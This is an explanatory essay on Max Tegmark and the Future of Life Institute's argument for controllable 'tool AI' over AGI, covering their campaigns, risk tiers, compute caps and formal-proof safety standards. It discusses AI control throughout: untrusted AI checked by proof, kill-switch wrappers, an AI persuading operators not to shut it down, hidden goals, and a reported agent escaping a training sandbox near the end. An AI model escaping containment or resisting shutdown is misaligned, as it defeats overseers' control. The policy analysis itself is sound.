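# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute's case for tool AI instead of AGI

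## Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute and their campaigns

The physicist Max Tegmark uses the term "tool AI" for artificial intelligence that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Since October 2024 he has argued that tool AI can deliver almost everything people want from AI, so nobody needs to build machines that match or beat humans at every mental task. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that he co-founded and leads as president, has used this argument in its campaigns. FLI opposes the race towards smarter-than-human AI and proposes that companies build tool AI instead.

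FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It lobbies legislators, funds research on AI safety, grades AI companies on their safety practices and runs public campaigns, for instance against autonomous weapons. *Our Position on AI* (2024) gives FLI's mission as steering technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, and the author of the book *Life 3.0*. Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist and a co-founder, was FLI's executive director and is now its chief executive. Tegmark supplies most of the talks and slogans, and Aguirre writes most of the long policy documents.

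An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and actions with little human intervention. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a definition Tegmark takes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all people at essentially all of those tasks. Before Tegmark used the phrase "tool AI", Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea in a 2012 essay on the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about the dangers of advanced AI. A tool in Karnofsky's sense reports answers and leaves action to the user, much as Google Maps displays a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Tegmark uses the term more loosely and counts self-driving cars as tool AI, although they constantly act by themselves.

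### From a pause to safety standards

FLI made its best-known demand in March 2023, in an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company paused. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who shares many of FLI's worries, welcomed the letter at the time but now thinks he was wrong to. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he complains that opponents have used the letter ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted the pause.

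By May 2024 FLI had a longer list of demands and the outline of an alternative, though it did not yet call that alternative "tool AI". It still supported a pause on frontier experiments, and it also supported a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years. Its later campaigns rest on a claim in its position paper that the vast majority of what people want from AI, from health advances to relief from drudgery, "can be achieved without runaway general AI capabilities".

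In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark criticized the "entente", a strategy he attributes to the RAND Corporation and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The strategy calls for democracies to gain a lead on powerful AI by scaling it up quickly and keeping chips away from their rivals. Tegmark calls this contest a suicide race because, in his view, everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish line. He would rather have countries go "full steam ahead with tool AI", subject to national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. The same standards would apply to AGI, which would fail them today because nobody knows how to control it. Companies could not deploy AGI, or even develop it where it might prove uncontrollable, until they showed quantitatively that it was safe.

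The pause letter called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and those six months passed. A safety standard has no expiry date, and it requires the company that wants to build a system to show that it is safe. It also gave FLI a policy to support.

A month later, on 12 November, Tegmark made the argument to a trade audience at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. He said tool AI could create an inspiring future "as long as we don't build AGI, which is unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) describes a show of hands in which plenty of people wanted AI that cures diseases, but Tegmark could not see a single hand for AI that makes humanity economically obsolete and replaces it. This is weak evidence of public opinion, since no company would describe AGI to its customers in those words. But FLI's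 later campaigns divide AI into two kinds and ask people to choose in much the same way.

The same month, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Tegmark replied in the Future of Life Institute's *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* (2024). He argued that a system better than humans at general problem-solving is by definition better than humans at AI research, and can therefore improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. He wrote that nobody can predict or control such a system, or reliably align its goals with human ones. In a race, he argued, nobody will get the chance to learn how, and every competitor will have a reason to hand more decisions to the machine. He concluded that the programme would almost inevitably end with an uncontrollable intelligence that could be running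 the systems that keep the United States secure. He called on government and industry to develop "game-changing" tool AI instead.

The first step holds if one accepts the definition of AGI. The speed is less certain, because better AI research also needs chips and experiments that take time. The reply was useful to FLI because it opposed AGI on grounds of American security. The commission had treated AGI as a prize in the rivalry with China, and Tegmark answered that it was a threat to the United States whoever built it. When he posted his Lisbon talk online on 23 November, he added that AGI is so uncontrollable "that China won't want it either".

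In February 2025, FLI published proposed safety standards that sort AI systems into risk tiers, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) followed on 5 March. It discusses why and how to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and what to build instead.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched its next mass appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A short paragraph of context precedes the demand and opens with tools: "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." It then objects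 that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

Tegmark drew the same contrast the following week in an interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said most people want AI tools that "by definition" we can control. This makes control part of what "tool" means, so someone has to show that people can control a system before calling it a tool is justified.

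The signatories were an unusually mixed group. FLI's launch release, now on its website under a later date as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, several evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. The total grew from the 32,214 that Mowshowitz reported soon after the launch to the 134,015 now listed on the Future of Life Institute's overview page *Artificial Intelligence*. At one point the statement's own site showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

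The Future of Life Institute (2025) accompanied the statement with a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Some 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until there is proof or scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark used the second figure to claim in the launch release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim, because the other 95% includes people who want somewhat more regulation and people who have no opinion. The 64% figure is the relevant one for FLI's demand, and it is a clear majority but far from unanimous.

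The 2025 statement demands a stricter measure than FLI's earlier campaigns but applies it only to more advanced systems. FLI had moved from a pause of months, through standards that a company could in principle meet, to a prohibition that scientists and the public would both have to agree to lift. But the 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of chatbots and the 2024 essay would have stopped AGI, whereas the 2025 statement mentions only superintelligence. Read literally, it leaves a company free to build a machine exactly as capable as a person. Tegmark's reply to the commission explains why he might not see this as a retreat. If AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence, a government that wants to prevent superintelligence has to stop before AGI. FLI never asked for an end to all AI, and from 2024 on it insisted that people would give up little by waiting.

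The most serious criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. According to Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, Ball objected that it sounds agreeable only because it leaves out the policy, and that no concrete version would be pleasant to sign. Ball thought stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with enormous power, which he considered worse than the danger. He also disliked the statement's conditions. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a flat "never" but could not see how existing research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe".

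Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by arguing that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that the details came later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, put the demand more modestly in FLI's release: it was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Ball replied to Tegmark that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out, and his argument is the stronger one here. Tegmark's analogy answers the complaint about vagueness, since laws often begin as slogans, but it is much less helpful on enforcement. A country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, but a ban on superintelligence fails for everyone if one laboratory anywhere ignores it. The two men later debated the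 question at length on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira, who published it as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

### Tools against replacements

On 9 February 2026, FLI announced Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign aimed at voters that could cost up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026) quotes the script in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. In a change from FLI's earlier vocabulary, it uses "tools" in the everyday sense: "We've always had tools that made us faster and more capable". It also claims that those tools never replaced the people who held them, though power looms arguably did replace handloom weavers.

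*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed on 4 March 2026. It came out of an FLI meeting in New Orleans in January, at which Aguirre asked for shared principles to oppose what he called the "race to replace". Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum describes the day in *Keep the Future Human*. The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, and only the first heading deals mainly with control over powerful systems. The others cover topics including monopolies, children, privacy and liability. The preamble describes a path on which "trustworthy and controllable AI tools amplify rather than diminish human potential". The clause on superintelligence repeats the 2025 demand in slightly softer form, requiring scientists to agree that it "can be done" safely, where the earlier text has "will be done". The declaration does not call for a ban on AI agents, but it requires independent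 review before highly autonomous systems are developed, unless it is obvious that people can control them.

Just over 900 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration, among them Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft. According to Dawn, Tegmark told reporters that nobody had presented such a clear alternative with so broad a coalition behind it. But the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles, and in a separate statement it warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. A poll the previous autumn found 64%, but it surveyed all adults, so the two results do not establish a trend.

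Aguirre's essay series *A Better Path for AI* came out in May and was meant to turn the principles into policy. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) sums up the series' message as "building powerful AI tools that augment humans rather than replacing us". Aguirre describes simultaneous races to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their work and build superintelligence. As an alternative to all of them, he proposes purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with legal liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system, according to the notes for FLI's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. Liability is meant to achieve part of what a ban would. A launch text that one signatory, Donline (2026), reposted on 12 May describes a framework that ties responsibility to autonomy, so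 that controllable tools become a better business than autonomous agents.

FLI's new talk of replacement helped it reach unions, churches and parents, who have their own reasons to distrust AI companies, but it also made "tool" harder to define. Whether people can control a system is a separate question from whether it replaces them. A translation program that does one job and stops on command easily meets Tegmark's 2024 definition, and it can still put translators out of work.

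FLI continued its campaign in the autumn with a Pro-Human Assembly of more than 650 people in Washington. In September a group of heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier AI models. FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded for the institute on 28 September, calling for pressure on companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Unlike the 2025 prohibition, this demand concerns what the companies are doing now.

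## What counts as tool AI and how a system would qualify

In its campaigns, FLI asks people to choose tool AI over AGI, which requires a way to tell the two apart. Tegmark, Aguirre and FLI have each defined tool AI, but their definitions do not cover the same systems.

### Three definitions

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. The definition does not limit how capable the system is or how much it does by itself. He counts self-driving cars as tools, and also today's military AI, because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. That is a reason to expect them to try to keep control, but it does not show that they will succeed.

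Tegmark writes that AGI does "currently not" meet the definition, which leaves room for it to do so later. He says a company that found out how to control its AGI could sell it as tool AI and make great profits. In a comment below the essay, he refers to "controllable tool AGI". So he uses "tool" to describe people's control over a system and "AGI" to describe what it can do, and one system could be both.

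Aguirre classifies AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of ability) and intelligence (competence at tasks), which his essay shows as three overlapping circles. Full AGI sits in the middle, where all three are high, and Aguirre suggests reading its initials as "autonomous general intelligence". At present only humans combine all three. Tool AI lies outside the middle. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, he gives an example for each property: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. He expects systems with two of the properties to be more useful and riskier than those with only one.

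Aguirre wants tool AI to be under guaranteed human control as well as outside the middle of the diagram. He says a chainsaw is dangerous but, unlike a pet tiger, not inherently unsafe. He also allows people to combine limited components into a highly general and highly capable system, as long as humans can monitor how the parts work together. This makes his boundary less clear than the diagram suggests, because a regulator would have to decide whether to judge the parts or the whole system.

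The third definition, from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), counts a system as a tool if people can control it and if this is shown with the level of assurance its risk tier requires. FLI uses Aguirre's three properties to decide how much evidence of control a company must supply. A weak chatbot qualifies without any evidence, while an AGI qualifies if its maker can prove mathematically that people can control it.

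An AGI with such a proof would therefore count as a tool under FLI's definition and, if it served specific goals, under Tegmark's. It would still be in the forbidden middle of Aguirre's diagram, although he accepts that humanity might one day choose to build "genuinely controllable AGI". Tegmark and FLI's proposal for AGI is closer to a licence that no company can yet obtain than to the ban that a voter could reasonably expect on hearing "tools instead of AGI".

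Within days of Tegmark's essay appearing on the online forum LessWrong, Gordon Seidoh Worley asked what he thought of the many arguments that tool AI is no safer than other AI, because it might still seek power or do great harm under human control. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the standards and nobody could release it. The burden of proof would lie with companies, as it does in aviation and pharmaceuticals. For controllable tools that could still do great harm, he pointed to the rules on who may use plastic explosives.

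Worley was not satisfied and called the definition "very nonstandard", because most people would take a tool to be something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. He thought Tegmark had only renamed what researchers already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, with too little detail for anyone to act on. Worley is right about the term. If tool AI is controllable by definition, calling it controllable doesn't help anyone control it. But Tegmark's reply does contain a policy, which is that the company must supply the evidence before its product can go on the market. The complaint about missing detail was fair in October 2024, and FLI's standards partly addressed it four months later.

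### The five risk tiers

The Future of Life Institute counts how many of three properties a system has strongly: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things nobody specifically trained it to do and can learn new tasks. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. The count determines which of the first four tiers a system falls into, and computing power alone places a system in the fifth.

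| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | National authorities audit the system's safety, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | The company registers with its national authority | National authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
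| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | National authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specification |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP for training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second for running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in Tier 4 lasts until countries agree to lift the cap. Until then no evidence of control is enough, however good.

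FLI assigns tiers to three of the systems below: AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model; and o3, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024. The tiers for the other systems follow from FLI's definitions and examples.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
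| GPT-3 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives | 1 or 2 |
| MuZero | Weak outside games | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
| Late-2026 agent | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3 |

GPT-4 would also be in Tier 1, because FLI lists it as general but neither autonomous nor expert. Under the Tier 1 rules, OpenAI could have trained it without telling any authority. Less than two years before proposing these tiers, FLI had asked companies to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4.

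A self-driving car moves up a tier when it becomes as good as an expert driver. The higher tier also requires a numerical estimate of the car's risk, which a company with a good car can get from its crash statistics, so asking more of the better car is less perverse than it may seem.

FLI's classification of MuZero is harder to defend. DeepMind built MuZero to master chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games without being told the rules. FLI names it as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, which puts it in the same tier as o3, even though o3 can answer doctoral-level questions in biology and chemistry and MuZero plays games. A literal reading of FLI's definition of autonomy could even put MuZero in Tier 3 with AGI, since a game of Go takes many steps and MuZero plays without supervision. These problems arise because FLI counts a system's properties without considering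 what the system can do with them.

The same method can also place a system too low. An AI expert only in virology would be strong in only one property, so a company could train it without registering. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier. Regulators would need many such exceptions, and the scheme would depend less on the three circles and more on a list of dangerous abilities.

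The late-2026 agent is the most important entry because companies already sell such systems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under a single researcher spent 11 days writing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Agents that can do this, and that run on general-purpose language models, are strong in all three properties on any ordinary reading of FLI's definitions. FLI's standards would require a formal proof of control from their makers before deployment. According to *Keep The Future Human*, such proofs have so far been limited to "quite short programs and simple properties", so in practice the standards would take the leading agents off the market.

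### What a quantitative guarantee requires

Tier 2 is less strict but may be almost as hard to satisfy. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a statement of how probable some event is, along with "a reason to believe that number". Tegmark's examples are jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below 0.0001% per year.

An engine maker can justify a numerical estimate of failure risk because engineers understand how engines fail and can run the same engine for thousands of hours. Neither is true to the same degree for a general language model. Aguirre himself explains that such a model's range of tasks, behavior and outputs can all be unpredictable. Some users also deliberately try to make the model fail, which rarely happens with engines.

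A commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, whom Tegmark addresses as Boghdan, could not see how anyone would build a very confident quantitative guarantee for o1-preview, o3's predecessor. He asked whether the West should therefore ban it or abandon that whole line of technology. Tegmark replied to a different part of the comment, but FLI's standards imply an answer. They put o3 in Tier 2, so OpenAI could not have released it without an approved figure for its risk. "Full steam ahead with tool AI" would then have excluded the best chatbots of early 2025, at least until someone found a way to measure their risk.

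### The caps on computing power

FLI and Aguirre propose the same two caps. Aguirre means them as a backstop against superintelligence, and he concedes that they are crude. He writes that the caps would be unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless they were quite low.

Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks. The cap on running a system is at least ten thousand times higher, at 10^20 FLOP per second. But reasoning models need more computation because they work through many attempts before they answer. By Aguirre's rough estimate, o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, which a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. To keep up with that person, o3 would have to run at about the cap.

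Nobody has shown that a released model exceeds the training cap, though one is very close. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or half the cap. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles about every five months. According to New York Times figures that the newsletter writer Michael Parekh relays in *AI* (2026), OpenAI used "nearly an octillion" (10^27) calculations to train GPT-6 Astra, which would put it just under the cap.

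Whether GPT-6 Astra is under the cap could depend on the counting method. Aguirre would include data preparation, later fine-tuning and the training of any larger model whose outputs a company used as training data. Published estimates seldom include all of these. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its earlier models, Aguirre's method could put it over the cap.

A more serious difficulty is that some very capable models are far below the cap, which Aguirre chose in early 2025 to be larger than any existing training run. LessWrong user backslashN reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. Another user pointed out that this statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

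Aguirre expected something like this. He cites a finding that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. Epoch AI says that regulators will have to either raise a threshold over time or deal with a large number of models. If the cap is meant to track danger, it has to be lowered while more companies are becoming able to reach it.

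### Proof as a route to approval

Tier 3 requires formal verification, which means a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. In his Lisbon talk, reported by Nextgov, Tegmark outlined how companies might achieve this. People would write the specification for a tool, and a powerful but untrusted AI would write both the program and the proof. A simple checker would then go through the proof line by line.

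People need to trust the checker and the specification, but they do not need to trust or understand the AI. Tegmark compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. If the AI hides a flaw in the program that breaks either condition, no valid proof exists and the checker rejects any proof the AI submits.

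Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out the idea in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). The subtitle confirms that Tegmark did not regard controllable AGI as a contradiction. In their approach, an AI would extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which the company would deploy instead of the network. This avoids having to prove things about the network itself, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. The approach is plausible for a narrow skill, but nobody has done it for anything as broad as a language model.

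Language models have quickly become better at writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three languages and tested whether models could write code that the checker would accept as meeting them. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a system for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas Lean usually needs more of the argument spelled out. On an older Dafny-only test, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

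Most of those problems are small. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence that the method can scale, because it is very long and the checker accepted all of it. Writing long proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle to Tegmark's plan.

The specification is a bigger problem, because nobody has a statement of "this system will not cause major harm" comparable to that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what it means, and they had a proof to work from. In the vericoding test, Bursuc and colleagues gave the models ready-made specifications.

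Noosphere89, another commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, objected to Tegmark's reliance on proof. He wrote that formal methods could make software far more secure, which would be a huge win, but could not establish that a program is no threat to anything else in the world, or that a virus will not harm people, because nobody can list every indirect effect for the proof to rule out. He also mentioned a bet about locks, which would be far easier to verify than an AGI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Ben Goldhaber, who both work in the field, bet on whether anyone can use formal proof to design three locks that cannot be opened illegitimately. Goldhaber bet that it was possible, and the bet resolves in 2027.

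One reply is that the specification does not have to mention harm. Keep The Future Human suggests proving something narrower, such as that a human can shut the system down, about a "wrapper", a smaller program around the AI. This works for part of what FLI demands in Tier 3, because cybersecurity and a kill switch that nobody can remove are largely matters of software and hardware. But FLI also requires robustness to malicious use, which raises Noosphere89's problem again because it depends on what people do with the answers. And while a proof can show that the kill switch works when someone presses it, it can't show that the AI will never talk its operators out of pressing it.

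Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that society should demand numerical limits on risk from AGI, as it does for aircraft and reactors. He thought it would be "crazy" to launch AGI without them, especially since a superhuman mind might actively search for weaknesses in the safeguards. This is a good argument for caution, but it does not make the specification easier to write. If nobody can write one, Tier 3 amounts to a ban with no end date, and FLI's promise that companies will "innovate to meet" the standards does not apply to AGI.

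Noosphere89 preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, and said he might support a rule requiring developers to estimate the chance of catastrophe at below 1%. Aguirre's version of the tiers, which came a month after FLI's, is closer to this position than FLI's is. For Tier 3 he asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. He mentions provable safety as one way to earn an exemption from strict liability, but does not require it for approval. A system with good evidence of safety but no formal proof could conceivably pass Aguirre's test and fail FLI's.

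The proof route also depends on an AI that may not qualify as a tool. Tegmark's plan needs an untrusted AI powerful enough to write complicated programs and prove things about them, and the agents that do this best in 2026 belong in Tier 3. A company could keep such an AI inside a laboratory and release only code and proofs that had passed the checker. FLI's standards might allow that, since the strictest requirements apply at deployment, but the company would still have to train the AI. Tegmark wants safety rules to cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as its sale, so he would have to explain why this AI is an exception.

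## The argument that AGI is unnecessary, uncontrollable and preventable

FLI's standards could keep AGI off the market for decades, and Tegmark accepts that. He told his Lisbon audience that AGI was unnecessary, undesirable and preventable, and he thinks it undesirable mainly because nobody will know how to control it when it arrives. People will lose a lot by waiting if they need AGI for the things they most want, and a long wait is pointless if companies can learn to control it in time. If nobody can prevent AGI, a country that waits only lets another build it first.

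### What people would give up

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark supports his claim that tool AI is enough by pointing to the Nobel Prize it had "just won", meaning the 2024 chemistry prize, half of which went to two of AlphaFold's makers. He also lists self-driving cars that prevent road deaths, better technology for generating and storing energy, and education customised to each pupil. AlphaFold is his best example because it is extremely good at one task and does little else. Education is a worse example because a tutor that can answer whatever a pupil asks, in any subject, is a general language model, and the better it gets, the closer it comes to what FLI wants to restrict.

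Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because it already has human ones who would do better work with better tools, and that the same goes for medicine. But he admits that "the cure to all diseases" will take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people who rush may lose everything. If they wait until AGI is safe, they can still build it, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

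"Almost everyone" is an overstatement. Tegmark speaks of waiting "another couple of decades", and about 60 million people die each year, so roughly 1.2 billion would die during that wait. Suppose, unrealistically, that AGI built now would prevent all those deaths, and that waiting would remove the danger completely. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, rushing would save more lives than waiting if the chance of AGI killing everyone was below about 15%. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. Tegmark regards loss of control as the default outcome, so on his view waiting is clearly worth it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably disagree, at least if they ignore future generations.

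### Mathematics as a test

Tegmark wrote in 2024 that AGI would add little to what tool AI would soon deliver. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence against that claim so far. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, which it attributes to an unreleased "internal frontier model" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. The average result took about three hours of thinking by the standards of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

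One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. She told her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the model's proof used "a completely new bizarre code". Aaronson (2026) adds in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood hardly any of the new proofs.

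On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it by machine four times, once with an independently written checker, and found no errors. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

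A narrow tool might have managed all this eventually. DeepMind had built AlphaGeometry specifically for mathematics, but OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei stressed at the time that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology", as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reported.

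OpenAI's success leaves open whether a narrower system could have done the same. A system that proves theorems needs knowledge of mathematics but not of biology or persuasion, and Lean can check its proofs automatically during training. A model trained on all of mathematics and nothing else would arguably count as narrow under FLI's classification and stay out of the AGI tier. But Alpöge wrote that the Riemann proof needed far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student, and a model trained on everything may be better at finding such connections. Nobody knows how much that matters. Still, the general models succeeded first, and Aguirre himself acknowledges that doing without AGI would mean delay.

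Human mathematicians were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result amid rumours of the AI proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Maria Masullo attempts a separate proof, though he admits it is far from ready.

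Tegmark's defenders might answer that people directed these models, as they direct any tool. This is partly true of the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose the line of attack and guided Claude to the right setting, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he published the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. For most of OpenAI's results, people directed the model with a single prompt. That hardly meets Aguirre's standard, which is that humans should be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a tool does and keep the important decisions. In Karnofsky's older sense, however, a model that receives a question and returns a proof is still being used as a tool, because it leaves all action to the reader.

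Understanding an AI model also matters less in mathematics than in most subjects, if only its checked proofs leave the laboratory. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Medicine has no such checker, so doctors have to test new drugs on patients, often for years, and AGI could not skip most of that testing. AGI would therefore probably speed up cures less than the mathematical results suggest.

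Tegmark's premise holds up fairly well for the benefits he listed in 2024, but less well for scientific discovery. He could count the models behind the proofs as tool AI if people can control them. But he would then have to show that AGI is uncontrollable before he could show that it is unnecessary.

### Whether control will come in time

Tegmark argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the exact date of its arrival doesn't matter to him. He does not argue that controlling it is impossible. To show how fast AI was progressing, he pointed out that forecasts kept getting shorter. Ten years before his essay, most AI researchers thought that something like GPT-4 was decades away.

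Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how a staff member told Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. The full proof came three months later. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was still 2035 just before the announcement, although many forecasters had not updated their numbers recently.

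Tegmark complains that companies mostly train language models not to say bad things, rather than training them not to want bad things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. Researchers cannot properly measure a language model's goals, or even define them. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and called research on controlling such hybrids "extremely primitive". Companies spend much less on this work than on making their models more capable.

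An incident at OpenAI supports Tegmark's argument about control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment built to contain it. One escape does not show that AGI is uncontrollable, and OpenAI did stop, but the incident shows that even a well-funded company can fail to contain an agent in a sandbox it built.

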